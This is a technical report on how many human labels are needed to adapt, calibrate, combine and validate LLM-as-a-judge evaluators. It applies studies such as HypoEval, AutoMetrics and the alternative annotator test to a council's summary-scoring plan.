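X holds the metric scores, each rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and y holds the human labels. Each metric's weight is proportional to its correlation with the labels. If three metrics have correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, their weights are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The method works better with small samples because it doesn't have to estimate how the metrics correlate with each other. The system keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, fits the regression again, and drops any generated metric whose weight is negative.

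Useless metrics can still pass by chance. If all 30 metrics were worthless and independent of one another, the typical size of the strongest correlation, positive or negative, would depend on the number of labels.

| Labels | Strongest correlation among 30 useless metrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.36 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 640 | 0.09 |

With 20 labels, a worthless metric can look as good as a decent judge. With 80, metrics with a true correlation of 0.4 or more should usually be distinguishable from worthless ones, and more labels will seldom change which metrics the system picks.

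Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics with 5 to 160 training labels for sentence simplification, and with up to 640 for chatbot helpfulness and code completion. On all three tasks, performance stopped improving at around 80 labels. With fewer labels it was lower on average, mainly because it varied so much from one random sample to another. A team with 20 labels might get a judge nearly as good as one built with 80, or a nearly useless one, and would have too few labels to tell which.

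Adapting a judge with few labels can go wrong, as it did for travel planning. The dataset had only 72 rated plans, 37 of which were available for training. The table gives Kendall correlations with 95% intervals over five runs.

| Model | Plain judge | AutoMetrics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.20 ± 0.13 | −0.03 ± 0.17 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.28 ± 0.19 | 0.37 ± 0.08 |

With GPT-4o-mini, 37 labels made the judge worse than using none, but the same number seemed to help with Qwen3 32B. The paper's statement that AutoMetrics beat every baseline on all five tasks is therefore true only for Qwen. Neither result is very reliable, because the intervals are wide and the test set was tiny.

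The existing metrics probably caused some of the trouble. In development tests with Qwen on travel planning, the system scored 0.43 with only generated metrics and 0.33 when it could also choose from the bank of existing ones. General-purpose metrics have little to do with travel plans, but one of them can easily match 37 labels by chance. AutoMetrics now uses only generated metrics by default when there are fewer than 80 labels.

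Fine-tuning did badly with this little data. Ryan and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, on each task. On product descriptions, with 57 training items, its Kendall correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.16 for a plain GPT-4o-mini judge and 0.33 for AutoMetrics using GPT-4o-mini.

Unlike HypoEval, AutoMetrics lost accuracy when one model generated the metrics and another applied them. This may be because HypoEval gives its five rubrics equal weight, while AutoMetrics fits its weights to one model's scores, and another model may be good at different things. Ryan and colleagues recommend rerunning the whole process whenever a better model comes out. A team that expects to change models should keep its labelled items so it can reuse them without paying for new ratings.

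More labels also help less when they come from the same few sources. In another test, Ryan and colleagues ran an airline-assistance agent eight times on each of 25 tasks, which gave 200 scored runs. AutoMetrics chose five metrics, then removed the two with negative weights. Ryan and colleagues suspect that metrics had begun to reflect quirks of those 25 tasks. Similarly, ratings of ten summaries of one planning report would improve the council's judge less than ratings of one summary from each of ten reports.

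### Whether people still need to rate each aspect

HypoEval and AutoMetrics both use an LLM to divide quality into parts, while people give simpler scores. The experts who labeled HypoEval's data rated coherence without separately rating logical order or tone. AutoMetrics can work from a single thumbs up or down per text. If these simpler scores are good enough, the council could ask raters for one overall score instead of ratings on the four aspects.

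For *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) had 24 trained annotators rate 250 conversations between a simulated user and an IT-help chatbot. Three people rated each conversation, which gave 741 usable forms. Each form had eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and one about overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions. They then trained a small neural network to predict each annotator's answers from GPT-3.5's.

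They tested the network on 223 conversations with real people, who rated their own conversations afterwards.

| How the overall score was predicted | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's overall score, unchanged | 0.14 |
| Network using only GPT-3.5's overall score | 0.21 |
| Network using all nine answers, trained only on people's overall scores | 0.23 |
| Network using all nine answers, trained on people's answers to all nine questions | 0.35 |
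| Network that also sees the person's own answers on the eight aspects | 0.72 |

Having the model answer eight extra questions hardly helped when people supplied only overall scores (0.23 against 0.21). It helped much more when the network had also trained on people's ratings of individual aspects. This suggests that a model's ratings of those aspects don't replace human ones.

However, the aspect questions gave the network nine times as many human answers, and extra answers on any subject might have helped. A network like this needs a lot of data. It has a separate set of weights for each annotator, so even the smallest version has more than ten thousand weights. The AutoMetrics regression has far fewer weights to estimate, and it often improved on a plain judge even though it had only one human score per item.

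The error figures in *LLM-Rubric* also don't fit its correlations. Hashemi and colleagues report a root mean square error of 0.42 points for the full method. People's satisfaction scores had a standard deviation of about 0.79, so a correlation of 0.35 implies an error of at least about 0.74 if both figures cover the same scores. They may have calculated the error and the correlation differently. The comparison between versions is probably more trustworthy than any single number.

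Without human scores, a team that breaks a rubric into parts can mistake greater agreement among its judges for a better rubric. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into sub-criteria and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the ones on which five LLM judges disagreed most. On SummEval, this raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, but their agreement with the experts barely changed (a change in Kendall correlation of −0.007, with an interval from −0.037 to 0.021). Agreement with humans did not clearly improve on two other datasets either.

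This seems to conflict with HypoEval, where rubrics written without labels raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.55. The results probably differ because Han and Kim had each judge consider all the sub-criteria and give one score, while HypoEval scored each rubric separately and averaged the results. Most of HypoEval's advantage also disappeared when it merged its rubrics into one prompt, so the extra scores may matter more than the wording.

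The council can probably predict an overall score using only overall labels and a simple way of combining machine scores, but it can't use those labels to check the individual metrics. A machine-written metric called "accuracy of the planning decision" might get a large weight because it tracks good writing rather than accuracy. The council would need human ratings of consistency to detect this, so it should collect aspect ratings for at least the summaries it uses for validation.

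### Why learning curves flatten

Hashemi and colleagues' learning curve flattened much later than the one for AutoMetrics. They trained the network on random subsets of the 741 forms, repeating each size 50 times. Performance was reasonable with 20% of the forms (about 150) and stopped improving at 80–100% (about 590 to 740). Much of that data goes into learning how each annotator uses the scale. Leaving out this personal adjustment reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.20, but the average annotator had completed only about 30 forms.

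The figures of 80 and 600 labels each mark the point where one method stopped improving, not the number that a writing task requires. With more than 80 labels, AutoMetrics' curve flattened at a higher level when the method could draw on the bank of existing metrics than when it used only generated ones. The tasks and labels were the same, so the lower plateau can't have been the best possible result. Ryan and colleagues say that a more sophisticated method might continue to improve with more data.

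The network in *LLM-Rubric* levelled off at a correlation of about 0.35, but reached 0.72 when it was given a person's own answers about each aspect. More labels wouldn't have closed that gap. GPT-3.5's answers to the aspect questions were poor, and a better model might have raised the whole curve.

A learning curve can also flatten while agreement with human labels is still low. On code completion, AutoMetrics reached a Kendall correlation of only about 0.15 with programmers' decisions to accept or reject a suggestion. Some of those decisions probably depended on things that can't be inferred from the code, such as what the programmer planned to write next. If so, even a perfect method's curve would flatten early.

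If the council's judge stops improving, the problem may be the method or the question, and more labels wouldn't solve either. To get some idea of which it is, the council can try a different method or a stronger model on the same labels. If that helps, the first method was the limit. If nothing helps and the planning officers also disagree with one another, the question probably needs rewriting.

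These curves also come from models that are well behind the current best. A stronger judge might need fewer labels because its ratings start closer to the raters', or it might make better use of a large set of labels. Until someone repeats the sweeps with current models, 80 labels is a reasonable number to plan for when using AutoMetrics, but it is a weak guide for anything else.

The council's cheapest option, which needs no labels, is to have a model write five narrow rubrics, score against each one separately and average the scores. That takes 12,000 extra judge calls a month, which would cost about $22 at the batch prices Han and Kim paid, or more for long planning reports. If the judge improved as much as GPT-4o-mini did on coherence, from 0.50 to 0.55, the council would need 143 labels instead of 153 to estimate each month's average with the same precision, which would save $100 a month.

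Spending $900 on 30 labelled summaries for HypoEval might then raise ρ from 0.50 to 0.58 and cut the monthly requirement by seven labels, to 136. That would save $70 a month, so the $900 would take more than a year to recover. Adapting the judge makes more sense if the council wants to act on individual scores, for example to find the worst fifty summaries each month. The council would still need separate labels to check that the new rubrics had helped. If it used the other 20 summaries in its pool, a measured ρ of 0.58 would have an interval from 0.18 to 0.81, which includes the original 0.50.

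## Experiments on correcting a judge's scores afterwards

HypoEval and AutoMetrics use labels to change how a judge scores. Correcting the scores afterwards takes fewer labels because it only requires estimating a few numbers, but it can't fix a bad ranking.

### Four ways to correct a score

Suppose the judge and the planning officers have scored the same ten summaries in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The judge's scores average 3.9 and the officers' average 2.9.

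| Judge's score | Officers' labels | Constant shift | Straight line | Isotonic regression | Quantile matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.21 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2.0 | 2.10 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 5 |

A constant shift subtracts the average gap, 1 point, from every score. A straight line also allows for a judge that uses more or less of the scale than people do. Fitted by least squares, it is

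corrected score = −0.56 + 0.89 × judge's score

Isotonic regression allows any shape that never slopes downwards. It takes the average label at each judge score and merges neighbouring scores where the higher score has the lower average. The officers gave a 2 to the summary that the judge scored 2, but an average of 1.5 to the two that it scored 3, so all three summaries get their overall average, 1.67.

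Quantile matching ignores which label belongs to which summary and lines up the two sets of scores by rank:

corrected score = F_H⁻¹(F_J(judge's score))

F_J gives the share of the judge's scores at or below a value, and F_H⁻¹ returns the human score with the same share at or below it. A judge's score of 5 doesn't change because 5 is the top score for both the judge and the human raters.

Small differences between these maps can greatly change how many summaries pass. The officers would pass six of the ten at the council's threshold of 3. Seven pass under three of the corrections, but the straight line turns a 4 into 2.99, so only three pass. A team that only needs pass-or-fail decisions could skip the correction and use its labels to choose the raw judge score that best separates passes from failures.

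### Why the ranking stays wrong

The judge in the table gave a 5 to a summary that the officers scored 3, and a 4 to one that they scored 4. A correction that preserves the judge's order can't rank the better summary higher. At best it can give both the same score, as isotonic regression sometimes does.

An LLM judge can be wrong about both the average score and the ranking of texts. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges with human ratings. On average, Llama 3 8B scored texts 23.0 points too high and Qwen2.5 7B scored them 9.5 points too high. Subtracting those amounts would correct the averages, but the judges' Spearman correlations with the human ratings would still be 0.26 and 0.30.

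A judge's poor ranking also limits how accurate its corrected scores can be. Even with unlimited labels, the best straight-line correction leaves a typical (root mean square) error of σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the human scores and ρ is their correlation with the judge's scores. A correction that gives the judge's scores the same mean and spread as the human scores leaves a larger error, σ√(2(1 − ρ)), because it keeps the judge's extreme scores even when they are wrong.

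| ρ | Error with the best straight line | Error with matched mean and spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95σ | 1.18σ |
| 0.5 | 0.87σ | 1.00σ |
| 0.7 | 0.71σ | 0.77σ |
| 0.9 | 0.44σ | 0.45σ |

Giving every summary the average human score, without using the judge, has an error of 1.00σ. When ρ is below 0.5, matching the spread makes individual scores less accurate than that. The straight line avoids this by pulling scores towards the middle, but at ρ = 0.3 its scores have only 30% of the spread of the human scores, so the council would hardly ever see a corrected 1 or 5. The line suits decisions about single summaries, while matching the spread suits a report on how many summaries get each score.

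In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested several corrections with very few labels. They used 1,636 recorded conversations between strangers, who had answered survey questions about how well their conversations went. They evaluated the corrections by Wasserstein distance, which is how far the corrected scores would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of people's scores. The table gives the averages for randomly chosen labels, where lower is better.

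| Correction | 8 labels | 32 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Constant shift | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Straight line, least squares | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Matched mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Straight line, fitted to the distribution | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

They chose 32 labels as a compromise between noise and cost. That is enough for a realistic distribution of scores, but it gives little information about individual conversations. None of the judges had a Spearman correlation above 0.32 with the participants' ratings, so matching the spread probably made individual scores less accurate than a plain average. The least-squares line did badly on this measure, which penalises shrinking the spread.

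A line fitted to very few labels can slope downward, which reverses the judge's ranking. If the true correlation is 0.3, this happens in about a quarter of samples of eight labels and about one in twenty samples of 32. Matching the mean and spread always gives an upward slope.

Züfle and colleagues then applied the same corrections to 200 calls about flight bookings. Matching the mean and spread reduced the average distance between the judges' overall scores from 1.44 to 0.29. But most judges were no better at picking the more successful of two calls than a rule that always picks the shorter one, which was right 65% of the time. People agreed with one another 84% of the time.

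### How much error correction removes

Subasic and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 17 correction methods on five datasets of texts scored from 1 to 5. Their four main judges were GPT-5, Kimi K3 (a very large open model from Moonshot AI) and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B. For each judge and question, they held out 30% of the scored texts for testing and fitted the corrections on the rest.

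| Correction | Median absolute error (points) | Change from raw scores | Change in Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label of the nearest judge scores | 0.52 | −33% | −15% |
| Quantile matching | 0.53 | −31% | −28% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | −28% | −1% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | −26% | +9% |

The raw scores had a median error of about 0.77 points. Any of these methods reduces that by at least 0.2 points, and the choice between them matters much less. The methods differ more in their effect on the score distributions. Isotonic regression made the distributions slightly worse by pulling scores towards the middle, while quantile matching clearly improved them.

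Quantile matching also had slightly smaller individual errors than the line, which the formulas above wouldn't predict. This is probably because the formulas are for squared error and the study measured absolute error. When most labels are 5s, a method that returns whole scores is often exactly right, while a line that returns 4.6 is off by 0.4 on each 5.

The median Spearman correlation stayed at 0.49, even though some of the 17 methods can reverse the order of scores.

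Correction also brought some cheaper judges close to the expensive ones. It closed 84% of the gap in average error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, leaving them within 0.023 points of each other. Smaller models gained less, and for Qwen3.5 2B the gap more than doubled. Much of the difference between large and medium-sized judges seems to come from how high or low they score overall, which labels can fix cheaply. The council should still compare correlations before switching to a cheaper judge, because a low average error doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

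### How many labels that took

For methods fitted in one go, using ten times as many labels reduced the error by only 4.3%. Subasic and colleagues give the number of labels as a percentage of all those available for fitting, which makes the smallest amount look smaller than it was. The table converts these percentages into approximate counts for one judge and one question. A source is the article, prompt or conversation that the judged texts respond to.

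| Dataset | Sources | Labels available for fitting | One tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiGGen Bench | 695 | 1,740 | 170 |
| FLASK | 168 | 1,130 | 110 |
| HelpSteer2 | 519 | 610 | 60 |
| SummEval | 100 | 1,060 | 110 |
| UPHELD | 408 | 840 | 80 |

The comparison therefore starts at 60 to 170 labels, so the 4.3% gain doesn't mean that 10 labels would be enough. With 60 or more labels, adding others barely improves a simple correction. A straight line has two numbers to estimate, and fitting it to n labels makes its typical error on new texts roughly √(1 + 2/n) times the lowest error a straight line could achieve. That is 10% higher with 10 labels, 3% with 30 and 1% with 100.

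They also tested rules for when to stop collecting labels. Five of the rules were adaptive, using the results so far to estimate when the error had levelled off. Always stopping at 100 or 200 labels worked better than any of these. Stopping at 200 gave about the same error as using every label, and stopping at 100 gave an error about 2% higher. The adaptive rules sometimes stopped far too early, and in the worst cases the error was more than ten times that of the best stopping point.

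Some claims that even fewer labels are enough look too optimistic. Quantile matching first came within 5% of the target error on SummEval after about 1% of the labels, or 11 summaries. But a noisy error curve can reach a target by luck and then move away from it. The errors at 200 labels and at the end were both about 5–6% higher than at the best point on the same curve, which suggests that the best points were partly luck. The appendix plots compare methods at their best points. If the medians do too, they overstate the performance of methods that had many points to choose from.

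The labels are also less independent than their number suggests. SummEval has 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, and a judge that misreads an article may misjudge several of its summaries in the same way. If m is the average number of other labelled summaries of the same article, and the judge's errors on them have a correlation of r, then n labels are worth about

n / (1 + m × r)

independent ones. Suppose r is 0.2. The 1,060 SummEval labels include about ten others per article for each summary, so they are worth about 340. A random tenth of them has about one other per article and is worth about 90. Ten times as many labels would then provide only about four times as much information, which may be part of the reason why the extra labels helped so little.

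Subasic and colleagues don't say that they kept all the texts from one source on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. If summaries of the same article ended up on both sides, the test would be somewhat too easy. The effect is probably small, since a correction uses only the judge's score, which doesn't identify the article. The council can ignore this problem if it labels only one summary per planning report.

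### When every item has its own rubric

BiGGen Bench was the only dataset on which no correction reached the target error, whatever the judge or the number of labels. It tests nine abilities and has a separate rubric for each task instead of one for the whole dataset.

Applying a single correction assumes that a judge's 4 means the same thing on every item. Suppose a judge scores one point too high under half of the rubrics and one point too low under the other half. The average error is zero, so the constant shift is also zero, and every score stays wrong by a point. A line or a quantile map can't help either, because you can't tell from a score which rubric the judge used.

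Fitting a separate correction for each of the nine abilities might help, but would take 270 labels at 30 per ability. BiGGen Bench has only three or four scored answers per task, too few to fit a separate correction for each task. The method with the lowest median error overall, which averages the labels of the answers with the nearest judge scores, failed badly on this dataset.

The rubrics may not be the whole explanation. Every dataset had the same target, an error within 5% of an average taken over all five. A dataset with noisier human scores could miss that target even if correction helped it as much as the others, and nobody tested the same tasks with a shared rubric. Still, the council has good reason to fit a new correction when it adds summaries of licensing applications, because the judge may not be as generous with them as with the existing summaries.

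### Combining several judges

Correction can't repair a ranking, but adding more judges can help if they make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out. The two judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* gave scores that had Pearson correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with people's scores, but 0.53 with each other. The best weighted average of the two would have a correlation of only about 0.36 with people's scores.

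Combining judges also takes labels, and more flexible combinations need more of them. A weighted average of three judges has four numbers to estimate, one weight for each judge and a constant. The most flexible method is a table that records the average human label for every pattern of scores. Three judges with five-point scores can produce 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 patterns, and seven judges can produce 78,125. If all 125 patterns were equally common, then after 100 labels a new summary would still have a 45% chance of having a pattern missing from the table. Judges tend to agree, so a few patterns are common and a new summary is less likely to have a missing one, but many of the other patterns will have only one or two labels.

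*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* compared such tables with simpler combinations, such as weighted averages, using seven judges on four datasets. It divided the labels into three blocks, one to rank the judges, one to fit the combinations, and one to test the combinations and pick one. The suggested split is 1:2:1, although other splits gave nearly the same results. The experiments used additional labels to evaluate the final choice, and kept texts from the same source in the same block.

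The simpler combinations had a lower average error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and in 11 of them the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. For coherence on SummEval, the differences were small. The table below converts the errors into points on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Labels used for fitting | Simpler combination | Table of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
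| 256 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 800 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Ranking the judges and choosing between combinations took 384 labels in addition to the 32 in the top row. With 800 labels, the best single judge had an error of about 0.85 points, so combining seven judges barely reduced the error on these summaries. Combining judges helped more on LLMBar, a set of difficult paired answers, where the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.219 with the best single judge to 0.183.

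When the total budget was only 16 or 64 labels, searching for the best combination did worse than a simple method fixed in advance in seven of eight comparisons, though one of those seven was nearly a tie. On SummEval with 16 labels, the typical error was 1.12 points with the search and 1.03 without it.

The table does perform better when the meaning of one judge's verdict depends on the others. The study included a constructed case in which the right answer depended on whether an odd or even number of six judges said yes. No weighted average can express this rule. Six yes-or-no judges produce 64 patterns, and with 16 labels, 77% of the patterns in testing were missing from the table's labeled data. With 512 labels, none were missing, and the table's mean squared error had fallen from 0.224 to 0.061.

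Real judges are unlikely to behave like that, but a milder version is plausible. The council might use one judge for accuracy and another for clarity, and want to publish a summary only if both approve. In a simulation of a similar rule, the table and the best simpler method performed almost equally well with 50 labels (0.139 against 0.137), and the table did slightly better with 3,000 (0.107 against 0.115). If the council already knows the rule, it can write it down and doesn't need labels to learn it.

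### Keeping weak judges

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that teams shouldn't drop their weaker judges. The study used four sets of paired answers with between 38 and 174 judges each, and compared using all the judges with using only the three, five or ten most accurate. Each judge's vote has a weight of roughly

weight = ln[a / (1 − a)]

where a is its accuracy on labelled pairs. A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. At 50% the weight is zero. At 30% it is −0.8, so the vote counts in favour of the other answer. A correction with three parameters then turns the total into a probability.

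In theory, adding a judge can't make the result worse if the team knows exactly how reliable it is and how its errors relate to the other judges' errors, but with limited labels the team has to estimate both. Li measured log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the right answer, so lower is better. After correction, the log loss on RewardBench 2 was lower with all the judges (0.006) than with the best five (0.013).

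These results are too good to believe. A log loss of 0.006 means giving the right answer a probability of about 99.4%. On another dataset, JudgeBench, a majority vote was right for 70.4% of pairs before correction and 100% afterwards. But the correction uses only the share of votes, so it must give the same result for all pairs with the same share, including those where the majority was wrong. Most likely, nearly all the labels had the same value, and the correction learned to give that answer regardless of the votes. On LLMBar, which both studies used, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* reports a log loss of 0.557 and an accuracy of 72% after correction, while Li reports a log loss of 0.012.

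This would also explain why the log loss fell so sharply at around 30 labels, so 30 isn't a reliable guide to how many labels a panel needs. The results before correction don't have this problem, and they support dropping judges. On JudgeBench, the best five judges were right 79.3% of the time, and all 38 together were right 73.9% of the time.

The finite-calibration study gives better support for keeping weak judges. With simpler combinations, using all seven judges was as good as using labels to choose how many to keep on LLMBar, and slightly better on the other three datasets. The selection procedure kept more than six judges on average for simpler combinations, but only two to four for tables. According to both studies, then, a team can keep its weaker judges if it combines them in a simple way. Li makes an exception for judges whose answers are often unreadable and those reliably worse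 than chance. With 50 labelled pairs, a judge would count as reliably worse only if it were right less than about 36% of the time.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) weights judges without any human labels by estimating each judge's reliability from its scores and those of the other judges. For a five-point scale, the method estimates five numbers per judge and aspect, one for reliability and four for the judge's cutoffs between scores. An older method, Dawid–Skene, estimates a 5 × 5 table for each judge and needs several times as many items to be equally accurate. Ahn reports that AGORA's combined scores correlate more strongly with human ratings on three benchmarks than scores combined in standard ways.

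The method assumes that judges make independent errors, so a bias they share can look like reliability. If human ratings were the exact truth and the errors were independent, the two judges that correlated with each other at 0.53 would have correlated at only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The combined scores also keep the judges' overall tendency to score high, so a team would still need human labels to correct for it.

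The council's 50 labelled summaries are too few to choose between combinations. A 1:2:1 split would leave about 13 for the final comparison, and a measured ρ of 0.5 on 13 summaries has an interval from −0.07 to 0.82. If the council wants to use several judges, it should decide in advance to take their plain average, which needs no labels to set weights. It could then fit one straight line on 30 summaries and test the result on the other 20.

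## Resampling and simulation studies of checking a judge

If the council labelled a different 50 summaries, it would measure a different correlation and might reach a different decision about its judge. To find out how often this happens, researchers start with a dataset that people have already labelled in full. They calculate the judge's agreement with people on the whole set, then recalculate it on many small random subsets of the same size. The share of subsets that lead to the wrong decision shows the risk of relying on that many labels.

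*Metric Match* used this design with 300 labelled texts per dataset, treating the judge's agreement on all 300 as the true value. It drew subsets of 5 to 50 texts, 40 times for each size, and checked whether the judge's agreement on each subset fell on the same side of a pass mark of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 as the true value. The main aim was to test non-random subsets. When no labelled dataset suits the question, researchers can simulate one by inventing the true scores and adding errors of a known size.

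### A correlation of 0.6

Suppose the judge's true correlation with people is 0.6, and the council will use it only if the measured correlation is at least 0.5. The table uses the same approximation as before, in which ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]/2 has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3).

| Labelled summaries | 95% range for ρ | Same range for ρ² | Chance of measuring less than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21–0.82 | 0.05–0.68 | 28% |
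| 50 | 0.39–0.75 | 0.15–0.57 | 16% |
| 100 | 0.46–0.71 | 0.21–0.51 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.50–0.68 | 0.25–0.47 | 2% |

With 50 labels, the council would wrongly reject this judge about one time in six. If the pass mark were 0.6, the council would reject the judge about half the time with any number of labels, because the true value is exactly 0.6.

The approximation assumes that both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when most summaries get a 4 or a 5. Resampling real data avoids this assumption but is limited by the size of the pool. A correlation of 0.6 measured on 300 texts has an interval of 0.52 to 0.67, so the "true value" is also an estimate. Large subsets also overlap, so subsets of 200 texts drawn without replacement from 300 vary only 58% as much as fresh samples of 200 would.

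A team with only 50 labels can resample them, drawing 50 with replacement each time. This method, called the bootstrap, often gives intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested it on averages and differences and advises against it for fewer than 100 items. In one example with 20 items, the 95% intervals from two common versions contained the true difference only 88% and 82% of the time.

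### Can the judge replace a person?

The council can't tell from a correlation of 0.6 whether it would do better to hire another planning officer. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge directly with each human rater. The test needs at least three people who have rated the same items.

1. Set aside one person's ratings, say officer A's.
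2. For each summary, measure how far the judge's score is from the other officers' scores, and how far officer A's is. If the others gave 4 and 5, a judge's 4 is closer than officer A's 3.
3. Calculate f, the share of summaries on which the judge is at least as close as officer A, and h, the share on which officer A is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether f is greater than h − ε. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost.
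5. Repeat this for each of the other officers, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The judge and officer A are scored against the same target, so a pooled label gives the judge no advantage that officer A doesn't also get. But the test still favours a judge that predicts the consensus. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge would give each item the average of its human scores.

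The number of labels needed depends heavily on ε. Suppose the judge is exactly as good as each of three officers. The judge is closer on a quarter of the summaries, the officer is closer on another quarter, and they tie on the rest. With the usual settings, if a sample matched these shares exactly, the judge would pass with 50 summaries at ε = 0.2 but would need about 190 at ε = 0.1. Real samples vary, so a team would need about twice as many for a good chance of passing.

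Calderon and colleagues measured this by resampling ten datasets, using the best judge for each. They drew three raters and a set number of items 100 times. At ε = 0.2, most of these judges passed with fewer than 100 items, and half passed with fewer than 50. At ε = 0.1, they typically needed 100 to 150 items. Halving ε doubled the number of labels instead of quadrupling it, which suggests that many of these judges were better than the people they would replace.

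No matter how many items people had rated, the judge failed on three datasets: SummEval, MT-Bench (comparisons of chatbot conversations) and LGBTeen (ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people). If a judge falls short of people by more than ε, extra labels only make it more certain to fail.

These failures depended partly on the settings, though. On the full LGBTeen data, GPT-4o won against three of the four experts at ε = 0.2, so its failure there seems limited to ε = 0.1. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini at first won against none of the experts. With four labelled examples in its prompt, it won against 77% of them on average, using 100 items and ε = 0.2. MT-Bench was the only dataset on which every judge and prompt tested failed at ε = 0.2.

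Passing the test doesn't prove that a judge can rank texts. On SummEval, the small model Mistral 7B had a Pearson correlation of only 0.12 with the experts. Yet among the judges given no examples, it was most often at least as close to the experts' scores as a random expert was. Of the experts' consistency scores, 89% were 5s, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight, but the council should also check the correlation.

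The choice of ε can decide whether a judge passes. Above 0.3, nearly every judge passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 nearly every judge failed. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. These values give a judge the most leeway where human labels cost the most, but mistakes may also do the most harm there. At ε = 0.2, a judge can pass even if f is almost 20 percentage points below h. The council should choose ε before it sees any results.

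It should also report how well its raters agree, because less reliable raters make the test easier for a given judge to pass. Calderon and colleagues found this in simulations with four answer categories, where they varied how often people and the judge made mistakes. When people and the judge were equally reliable, the judge passed with fewer than 50 items at ε = 0.2, but did not pass when ε was below 0.1.

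The council's original plan fits this test well, since three people would rate each of 50 summaries on four aspects. The council could test each aspect separately. But if it used 20 summaries to tune the judge, it would have only 30 left, the minimum for the standard version of the test.

### The price of a guarantee

In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (2025), Unell, Dullerud and colleagues start from a chosen precision and derive the number of labels that guarantees it. Their measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between texts rather than from differences between raters or random noise.

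The guarantee comes from a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an estimate is far from the true value. Unell and colleagues state that, with enough labelled texts, the measured ICC will be within a chosen margin of the true ICC with probability at least 1 − δ. They report that their bound is tighter than earlier ones in most settings.

A textbook version shows how such a bound works. If an estimate is normally distributed with standard error s, then

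probability of an error of d or more ≤ 2 × exp(−d² / 2s²)

With one judge and one human label per text, the standard error of the ICC is roughly (1 − ICC²)/√n. Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for n gives

n = 2 × ln(2/δ) × (1 − ICC²)² / d²

The table compares this number with what an ordinary 95% interval needs, for an ICC of 0.6 and δ = 0.05.

| Margin | Labels with the textbook bound | Labels with an ordinary interval |
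|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 76 | 40 |
| ±0.15 | 135 | 70 |
| ±0.10 | 303 | 158 |

The bound requires almost twice as many labels because it is designed to overestimate the risk of a large error. It also depends on the ICC, which the team doesn't know yet. To be safe for any ICC, the team would have to assume an ICC of 0, which would raise the number of labels needed for a margin of ±0.10 from 303 to 738.

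Many decisions need far less precision than that. Most of the best judges in Calderon and colleagues' study passed with fewer than 150 items, because the test only had to show whether each judge was above or below a threshold. Unell and colleagues' guarantee also assumes normally distributed scores, a large sample and an ICC that isn't close to 1. With five-point ratings and a few dozen labels, the first two assumptions may both fail, so the bound is better treated as a cautious planning figure than as a guarantee.

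### How raw judge scores produce false findings

Arawjo argues that it is never safe to run statistical tests on a judge's scores as if people had given them, however closely the judge agrees with human labels. Researchers often do this after reporting high agreement on a small labelled sample.

Say the council compares 500 summaries by its tool with 500 by its staff, and the two sets are equally good. Human scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge scores the tool's summaries 0.2 points too high. A bias that small hardly affects the judge's overall correlation with human scores, but it can easily produce a statistically significant difference between the two averages, making the tool look better. This happens about 48% of the time if the correlation is 0.6 and about 82% of the time if it is 0.9, because a more precise judge has less random noise to hide the bias.

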